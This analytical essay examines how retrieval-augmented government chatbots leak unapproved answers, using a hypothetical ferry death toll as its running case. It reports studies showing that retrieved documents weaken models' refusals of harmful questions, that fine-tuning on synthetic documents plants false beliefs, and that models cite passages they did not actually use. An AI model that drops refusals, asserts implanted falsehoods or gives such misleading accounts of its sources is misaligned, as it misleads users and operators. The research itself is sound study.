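If the instructions allow a model to use what it learned in training, it will usually try to answer even without documents. Thakur and colleagues tested this with questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 300 of them appeared only on wiki pages created after the March 2025 copy they searched. They found no sign that the models had learned those pages in training, so the right reply was to admit not knowing. Without documents, the 27 models did so in only 17.1% of their replies.

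Another 32.4% of the replies said that the thing asked about didn't exist, which the researchers call premise denial. For example, copper horse armour is a late addition to the game and gives 4 armour points. Even with passages about other kinds of armour, Qwen3 32B replied that the copper armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. If the ferry sank after the base model's training ended and nobody had yet added the communiqué to the index, a ministry's chatbot might similarly tell a worried relative that there had been no accident, which could look like an official denial.

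With no passages, turning on extended reasoning significantly lowered the share of honest admissions in 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison and raised it in none.

### When the passages are irrelevant

Irrelevant text can stop a model from giving an answer it could otherwise give from memory. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested each model only on multiple-choice questions it could answer from memory, with "unknown" as one of the options. The researchers added one to four documents on other subjects and told the model to combine the given information with its own knowledge.

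On one set of factual questions, five of the six models answered "unknown" 48% to 81% of the time. OpenAI's o1, the only one built for extended reasoning, answered "unknown" 6% of the time. When a firmer instruction told the models to state their own knowledge first, the rate fell below 5% for all six, so they could still answer the questions.

Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues for the claim that irrelevant context suppresses the trained answer in over 60% of cases across all the kinds of knowledge tested. But Cheng and colleagues report that figure only for scientific knowledge, and not specifically for irrelevant documents. Irrelevant context does suppress trained answers, but the effect varies a good deal with the model and the instruction.

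This suppression is a defect in a company helpdesk, but a ministry might welcome it, since a notice about harbour parking could make the model less likely to answer 40. An operator who raises the cut-off to exclude irrelevant text may therefore also make the base model more likely to give that answer. But o1's result suggests that irrelevant text may not suppress current reasoning models' answers much.

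### Judging whether passages are sufficient

Passages about the right accident that don't answer the question are harder to deal with than irrelevant ones, because they look useful. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates relevance from sufficiency. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context.

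Plausible here means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the true answer, and context can pass even if it is wrong. The communiqué is sufficient for the question of how many people died, even if the real number was 40. If the search also returns an official report of 15 deaths, the context becomes insufficient, because the definition excludes contradictions that the text doesn't resolve. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent a connection between them. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali taking a train to Marseille does.

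The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and tested whether a model could apply the definition of sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time. They then used it to sort 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which often require combining several facts. Even in these standard tests, much of the context was insufficient, including 55.4% in MuSiQue.

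For the 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, the models replied as follows:

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

With so few questions, each figure could easily be off by ten points, and all five models are old. On the larger sets, when the context was insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several steps. The best models still got 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context right. Some of those answers came from training. In other cases, a passage supplied a missing piece or the question had only two possible answers.

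Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These rates seem to cover all the questions, including those the passages answered, so part of the fall is due to retrieval supplying answers the models lacked.

### Selective generation

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, so a system that always abstained in those cases would lose correct answers. The researchers instead combined a yes-or-no label for sufficiency, from a smaller and cheaper model called FLAMe, with the answering model's confidence. To measure confidence in open models, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability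 for each and kept the one with the higher probability.

A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s))

Here c is the confidence, s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise, and the weights come from questions with known answers. The system abstains when the estimate is above a limit the operator sets. With a lower limit, the system answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers should be correct.

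Suppose the weights are 2, −4 and −1 and the limit is 30%. At a confidence of 0.6, the estimated risk is 20% with sufficient context and 40% without it, so the system answers only with sufficient context. At a confidence of 0.95, the estimated risk is only 14% even without sufficient context, so the system answers with or without it.

Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, the share answered correctly was 2–10% higher with this method than with confidence alone. The gain varied by test, and the sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue.

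This design is sensible for a medical or company chatbot, but it would alarm a ministry. If no approved document gave the death toll, a model trained on hundreds of articles reporting 40 deaths would be very confident in that figure, and the system would let it through. An operator who wants control over the source has to block every answer for which the retrieved documents are labeled insufficient, and accept losing the correct answers that the method was built to keep.

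### Abstention in newer models

Thakur and colleagues gave the same 27 models five passages per question, and the average rate of honest admissions on unanswerable questions rose from 17.1% to 56.4%. A list of leather, iron, gold and diamond armour apparently helps a model notice that copper is missing. The models differed widely:

| Model | Admitted not knowing, with five passages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% |
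| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B with extended reasoning | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% |

Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with these rates, so an operator can't assume that a newer base model will be better at admitting a gap. The test didn't include the vendors' largest models.

More elaborate retrieval often made models worse at abstaining. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the average abstention rate, as did rewriting the query and reranking the results. A better search presumably finds passages that come closer to the answer without containing it. Models also abstained less when a question came with a short story about the player's situation, which is roughly how people write to a helpdesk.

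An instruction to abstain can work very well or hardly at all. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on questions whose passages lacked the answer. With an explicit rule to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of these questions. Without the rule, one model answered 26.7% of one set. But when Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, the models still answered 40% to 99.3% of such questions.

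The tests differed in two ways that probably explain this. Setiawan removed every passage that supported the answer and made the models fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain". Chen and colleagues often left some of the support in place, for example by replacing one of two needed passages with a related one. If a ministry's corpus says who built the ferry and when, but not how many lifeboats it had, Chen and colleagues' result is the better guide.

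The rule to abstain also prevents some correct answers. In Setiawan's test, when every passage was supportive, the rule cut the share of questions that models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, although slightly more than half of the lost answers had been wrong. It also gave limited protection against false documents. When one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer, models under the rule still answered 41.6% of the time, because the passage seemed to contain an answer.

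*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether over 30 models would refuse flawed questions or contexts and give the right reason. The best refused correctly 73.0% of the time with one document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o rarely missed a flaw in the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models abstained too often, in both Japanese and English, and gave plausible answers that the documents didn't support.

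Training can make a model more cautious, but the model then usually declines more questions it could have answered. Trust-Align 3B, which was fine-tuned to abstain, scored 89.3% on the Minecraft test, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it tried to answer only 43.6% of the answerable questions. In contrast, when Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B with some training answers replaced by "I don't know", it abstained less often on MuSiQue than before and gave wrong answers more often.

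### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to instruct the model to decline to answer. The reply can politely mention what the documents do cover and suggest an office to call. This approach loses some good answers, and the operator has little control because the model decides each time whether it has enough information.

A fixed reply, such as "The official documents do not cover this question", gives the operator full control over the wording, and the software can send it without calling the model. It is less helpful because it can't explain what is missing or ask what the user meant. An empty result clearly calls for the fixed reply, but passages about the same accident will pass the cut-off even if they don't answer the question, so the operator needs a separate check that they contain enough to answer it.

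Chen and colleagues built such a check, RINSE, which runs before the model starts writing. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. The check takes about 37 milliseconds, so it adds little delay. But it would still misjudge many questions, and each mistake would either block a good answer or let a bad one through.

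In the Minecraft test, models that judged their passages insufficient could ask for up to two more rounds of search. With this option, the average rate of honest admissions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model had correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

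*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Unlike in the Minecraft test, even the first search did harm. Many of the unanswerable questions could be recognised as such from their wording, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, so a model could do better by thinking about the question than by looking for documents. The gaps in an official corpus are more like the missing armour in the Minecraft test, which a model can discover only by checking the documents.

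If the wider search stays within approved documents, the operator keeps control of the sources, but the search returns more documents that are related to the question but don't answer it. If it extends to the web, the chatbot can answer far more questions, but any foreign report of 40 deaths can enter the context.

The remaining option is to let the base model answer from its training, which is often the most useful fallback for everyday questions. The software can add a notice that the reply doesn't come from official documents, but the operator has no other control over the answer.

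### How much comes from the base model

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, and its approved corpus covers 700 of them. It abstains on 40% of the other 300, leaving 120 unanswered, and answers the remaining 180 from what it learned in training. If it answers all 700 covered questions from the documents, about one in five of its 880 answers has no approved source.

Raising the cut-off increases the number of questions that reach the model without the right passage. If m covered questions lose their passages and the model abstains on a share a of everything it has no passage for, then:

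unanswered = (300 + m) × a

uncontrolled = (300 + m) × (1 − a)

The table compares a chatbot that lets the model decide how to respond with one that sends a fixed reply whenever the search returns nothing. When the search returns related but insufficient passages, the model decides in the second design too. I have assumed that the search returns nothing for 50, 200 and 280 of the 300 uncovered questions at the three cut-offs, and for covered questions that lose their passage.

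| Cut-off | Answered from the corpus | Model decides: unanswered / uncontrolled | Fixed reply to empty results: unanswered / uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 700 | 120 / 180 | 150 / 150 |
| 0.75 | 600 | 160 / 240 | 340 / 60 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 240 / 360 | 588 / 12 |

Without a fixed reply, a stricter cut-off doubles the number of uncontrolled answers, although the operator probably raised the cut-off to gain control. With a fixed reply, a stricter cut-off nearly eliminates uncontrolled answers, but more than half of all questions go unanswered, including 300 that the corpus could have answered.

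A constant abstention rate of 40% also overrates the first design if models abstain less when they have no passages. At the Minecraft average rates of 17.1% for empty results and 56.4% for insufficient ones, the number of replies that don't admit a gap would rise from about 150 to about 490. Some of those replies would deny the question's premise, and a strict system message would probably reduce the total.

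### Whose views fill the gaps

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested whether commercial RAG products answer from training when their documents don't contain the answer. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products and found 18 questions that the documents couldn't answer. They asked each product those questions three times, for 54 attempts per product.

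Google's product answered 98.1% of the questions, OpenAI's 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. The sample of 18 questions is small, but the difference between Google's product and the other two is too large to be due to chance. Google's product had instructions to rely on the documents and was given wording to use when declining to answer. It gave 53 answers, and 33 were correct, so it must have been drawing on its training for many of them.

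That product ran on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, which responded that it didn't know 71.3% of the time in the Minecraft test. The settings differed, but so did the questions: the new Minecraft items couldn't have been in the model's training data, whereas the 18 questions were about public facts that might well have been. Models may be much more likely to break the rule when they can answer from training.

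For a disputed event, the answer a model learned in training comes with a point of view, because the base model's developer chose the training text and decided in later training which answers to reward. DeepSeek's own app, for example, has echoed Beijing's line on Taiwan. A ministry elsewhere that built its chatbot on DeepSeek could find that line in some of its 180 uncontrolled answers, and a ministry that used an American model could find an American newspaper's account of the ferry. Either ministry would then be publishing, under its own name, an account it had not approved.

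Answers given when retrieval finds nothing useful are probably concentrated in certain subjects. Governments publish a great deal about benefits, timetables and official achievements, and much less about failed inspections, protests or deaths in custody, which foreign newspapers and human rights groups often cover most. So the approved corpus tends to be thinnest on the subjects where the base model has the most training data and its answers are most likely to embarrass the authority. A test on 1,000 typical questions would understate the problem, because few of them would be about these subjects.

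### Silence as the intended result

An authority may not want to fill some of these gaps. If the ministry doesn't want people to discuss the lifeboats, it can leave the inspection report out of the corpus and have the chatbot send a fixed reply that the official documents don't cover the question. That reply is true, but it sounds like a limitation of the software, whereas a spokesperson's refusal to comment would show that the ministry was withholding something.

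GOV.UK Chat also leaves questions unanswered, but anyone can read the guidance and see whether it covers the subject. When a corpus is secret, outsiders can't tell a deliberate gap from an oversight, but they can look for patterns. They could ask the chatbot about the lifeboats on several ferries, including one that sank. If it answers for every ferry except that one, an oversight is less likely, though the inspection report might be missing for an innocent reason, such as a court case.

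The authority can also add a document with very little information, such as a statement that the cause of the accident is under investigation. Xie and colleagues found that models abstain more when the retrieved text contains evidence that a question has no answer. A holding statement might work similarly, since it gives the model something official to repeat in place of what it learned in training. The citizen would get a fluent reply with an accurate citation, and the operator would probably count the question as answered in its statistics.

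## How questions and answers escape the approved documents

A chatbot can also give an unofficial answer even when its corpus contains the official one. The communiqué with the toll of 12 may be in the index, but the software has to search for it and the model then has to use it.

### Questions that never reach the search

Suppose a pupil asks the ministry's chatbot for a short speech in memory of the ferry victims. The router may class this as a writing task and skip the search, and the model may then write a speech that uses the death toll from its training data, 40. The router may also class "How awful, how many was it again?" as small talk and skip the search.

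The Government Digital Service tests how well GOV.UK Chat's router sorts messages, but its published accounts do not include an error rate. Fanar's router mislabelled about one question in ten.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, measured how often models skip a search when searching is optional. The current version of the paper reports August 2026 tests of four commercial models that could search the web. On 288 questions about recent changes, such as who now runs a company, the models searched 87.5% to 93.9% of the time and got every question wrong when they didn't search.

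Another 783 questions covered older facts that the models could have learned in training, which makes them more like the ferry question. Kale's tables imply that GPT-5 mini skipped the search on about 22% of these and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13%. (The tables for the two larger models don't fit the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper.) When GPT-5 mini skipped the search, it was right 94% of the time. Most developers would be happy with that, but a ministry would not be if the model skipped the search and answered 40 from memory.

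More careful routers have the same drawback for a ministry. Tang and colleagues describe one called Rowen, which rephrases or translates the question and skips the search if the model's answers agree. A model trained on hundreds of articles reporting 40 deaths would easily give consistent answers, so Rowen would not search the approved documents.

The remedy is to search on every message. At the web-search prices Kale cites, this costs about one cent per search, or $10,000 for a million messages. A simple pipeline that always searched answered 85% to 91% of the recent questions correctly, compared with 61% to 71% when the models chose whether to search, although the two setups used different search engines. The drawback is that the model also receives irrelevant passages when a user sends a greeting or asks for a poem.

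The software can limit this by searching first and then deciding whether the results are worth using. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) supports that order, though its routers chose between lighter and more resource-intensive kinds of search. The best trained router sent only 13.4% of real queries to a lighter search. A system that tried the lighter search first and then checked the results handled 72.2% of real queries with that search.

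### Questions in another language

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025), Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues tested cross-language search on official documents from the United Arab Emirates. One collection contained 390 laws, each available in Arabic and English. They randomly kept one version of each law, so the index mixed both languages, and then asked about 1,600 questions in either language. The table shows how often the top 20 results included a passage with the answer, for two widely used embedding models.

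| Language of the question | Language of the law | BGE-M3 | Multilingual-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% |

With BGE-M3, the chatbot answered only 30% of English questions about Arabic laws correctly, compared with 68% when the languages matched.

When the researchers searched only documents in the right language, the differences almost disappeared, which suggests that the models can match an English question with an Arabic text. The trouble came from the mixed index, where English passages outranked the Arabic one that contained the answer. This can't happen in a corpus held entirely in one language, so such a corpus may work better for questions in other languages than a bilingual one. A similarity cut-off could still discard the right passage if scores are lower across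 languages, and results might be worse for a language with less training text than Arabic.

Taking ten passages from each language improved retrieval by about 3–5% for BGE-M3 and 20% for Multilingual-E5. This adds almost no overhead with two languages, but with nine, as on Egypt's Haseen platform, the same rule would return 90 passages.

Translating the whole index is more thorough but takes much more work, because someone has to check the translations and repeat the process whenever a document changes. In a fatwa, one badly translated term could alter the ruling. Translating each question instead adds only one step, but Amiraz and colleagues cite research in which translation-based methods failed with weaker translation systems.

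### Follow-ups that lose their subject

A citizen who has been asking about the ferry might write, "And who inspected it?" A search for those words alone could return a report on school inspections. That report is official, and the mistaken search looks like an ordinary gap in the corpus.

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) collected 666 conversations about material such as bank websites. Some questions made no sense without the earlier messages. For these, the best search system found 39% of the relevant passages in its top five results when it used only the latest message. The share rose to 52% when a model first rewrote the message as a complete question.

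Rewriting requires an extra model call for every message, and retrieval still does much worse on later questions than on opening ones. In *MTRAG* (2025), an earlier version of the test, retrieval with rewriting scored 0.89 on opening questions and 0.47 on later ones, though the later questions may simply be harder.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) controlled for difficulty by asking the same question either all at once or clue by clue. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, the clue-by-clue version lowered answer quality by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had written, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Quality also fell by 17% with no search, so retrieval causes only part of the problem. For some search methods, repeating the earlier clues nearly closed the gap. An operator's software could repeat them automatically,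 but this would make the prompts longer.

### Documents that users bring

A citizen can paste a foreign article into the conversation, and the model then has to weigh it against the communiqué. Models tend to favour government sources over newspapers, but Schuster and colleagues also found that all 13 models they tested favoured claims with a named source over claims without one. The models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation over smaller ones. If the software splits the communiqué into chunks and drops the ministry's name, an article from a famous newspaper therefore gains an advantage. Keeping the name on every chunk adds only a few tokens.

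The operator can go further and treat pasted text as claims to check instead of as evidence. The software would search the corpus for each claim, and the system message would tell the model to rely only on the results, though the model might not obey. This rule would also make the chatbot worse at innocent tasks, such as explaining a letter from the tax office, where the pasted text is what the user wants to understand.

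### Unsupported claims beside a correct citation

A citation can be correct even when the model didn't use the cited passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can write an answer from its training, then look through the passages and cite one that fits. According to research summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), up to 57% of citations in RAG answers arise this way. This doesn't harm the reader as long as the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. But the operator may conclude that the approved documents control the answers, when the answers come from training and the documents happen to agree.

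A cited source often doesn't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. It was the wrong paper in the other 15.9%, though that figure was 10.6% with a second grading model.

Those questions are much harder than looking up a death toll. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) used a small fixed collection of documents, which is closer to what an official chatbot uses. The sources supported 47.3% of the claims in the RAG answers, while 22.7% of the claims were unsupported or had no citation. These are rough figures from 13 answers. The first version of the paper reported that the sources supported 18.9% of the cited claims, but the corrected numbers imply about 54%.

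Even a low error rate adds up over a long answer. If 5% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, about a third of eight-claim answers will include at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). In its reply about the ferry, the chatbot might correctly cite the communiqué for the 12 deaths and then add, from its training, that the ship was overloaded.

The operator can have another model check each claim against its citation. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on deliberately difficult cases. Their scores for judging whether a source supported a claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the differences could have been due to chance. A cheap checker may therefore work about as well as an expensive one, but either would make many mistakes.

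It is also unclear how much automatic correction helps. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a pipeline that corrected its citations scored 0.758 for citation faithfulness, compared with 0.417 for GPT-5.5. But the corrections made no statistically significant difference, so something else in the pipeline probably explains most of the gap.

Checking also makes users wait, because the software can't show an answer until the check is finished. GOV.UK Chat's users already want faster answers. The Government Digital Service is considering showing the first part of an answer early, but it would have to redesign some of its guardrails.

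### When harmless documents weaken refusals

Supplying documents can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. The models should have refused in both cases. Another model judged whether each reply was unsafe, and two models judged the paragraphs.

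| Model | Unsafe replies without documents | With harmless documents | With harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe when given documents. Harmful documents had the largest effect, but they turned up in only 5.3% of searches, so most of the unsafe replies followed harmless documents. Gemma seemed unaffected mainly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions that its documents answered.

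In a sample of these replies, An and colleagues noticed that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. One model, for example, used a text on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, models added material from their training despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

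Another test directly measured whether models followed the instruction to use only the documents provided. It paired 445 harmless questions with randomly chosen documents, so a model that used only those documents should have got every question wrong. Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% correctly and GPT-4o 2.9%.

In a later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found a weaker effect. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions and chose the accompanying documents themselves. All five models were least safe when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe than it was without documents. The models were safest with random documents, often because they replied that the information wasn't there. The effect of harmless documents therefore seems to depend heavily on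 the model, and neither study tested the largest current models.

In one example, Qwen noted that the documents didn't contain the answer, then gave one from its training. A ministry's chatbot could reply that the official documents blame nobody for the sinking, then name the official whom foreign newspapers blamed. Neither study tested that kind of political question. An operator can run its own tests with documents in the prompt and filter the replies. An and colleagues also recommend safety training that includes retrieved documents, but that requires access to the model's weights.

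### Using the model without the search layer

People can avoid all these controls by using the base model directly. If the ministry built its chatbot on an open model, anyone with suitable hardware can download that model and ask it about the ferry. The download doesn't include the ministry's index, router or system message, so the model answers 40.

A change to the weights stays in every copy of the changed model. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-studied political example. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the rest. Because the researchers selected only prompts that R1 censored, these figures don't show how often it censors political questions in general. R1 censored prompts even when it ran on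 a private computer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's official app also has filters that interrupt or overwrite replies, and that a private copy doesn't include them.

But anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. Independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions. The resulting models refused less and kept R1's ability to reason.

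Changing the weights also takes a lot of work. One method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many generated articles and textbook passages that all treat a claim as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 models this way to compare with a new method of their own. Training each model used 10,000 documents about a single false fact. When challenged, these models stuck to the false fact more reliably than a model that had it only in the prompt. Their general test scores barely changed, but they became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

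*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the documents work best when they are consistent and state the claim directly, and that the apparent credibility of their source hardly matters. So the ministry's name would probably add little in training, even though it makes a passage in the prompt more persuasive.

If the official toll later rose to 15, the ministry would have to generate new documents, retrain and retest the model, and distribute the new version, and older copies would still answer 12.

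Sutradhar and Roger's new method makes updates easier by training a single model on thousands of facts so that it accepts any fact placed in a special tag in the prompt. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, the model presented the false fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, it abandoned the false fact more easily than the models trained on one fact. It also stops making the claim once the prompt is removed, so the method doesn't work without the search layer. And because the model learns not to mention where the fact came from, the method would be poorly suited to a chatbot that is supposed to cite official sources.

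### Official answers by default, or no other answers

Some operators only want ordinary users to see the official answer by default. Most of their users probably won't paste in foreign articles or download a model, so it makes sense to fix the common failures first. Searching on every message and rewriting follow-up questions are cheap. Checking every claim is slower and more expensive, and is most worthwhile where a mistake could hurt someone, as with benefits or medicines. Retraining would do little for this aim, because it would mainly affect people who have stopped using the official chatbot.

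Even rare failures matter if the operator wants users to be able to get only the approved answer. Suppose the approved toll is 12, but one reply in 100 gives it as 40. A casual user will almost certainly see 12, but someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of seeing 40 at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and can post a screenshot for others to see. The available remedies make such replies rarer but don't rule them out.

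Even if the government's chatbot worked flawlessly, people could still find the figure 40 through other models and foreign newspapers. Retraining the base model affects only people who use the retrained version without altering it. To block the figure entirely, the government would have to control which models and websites people can use, which it can't do through the design of its own chatbot.
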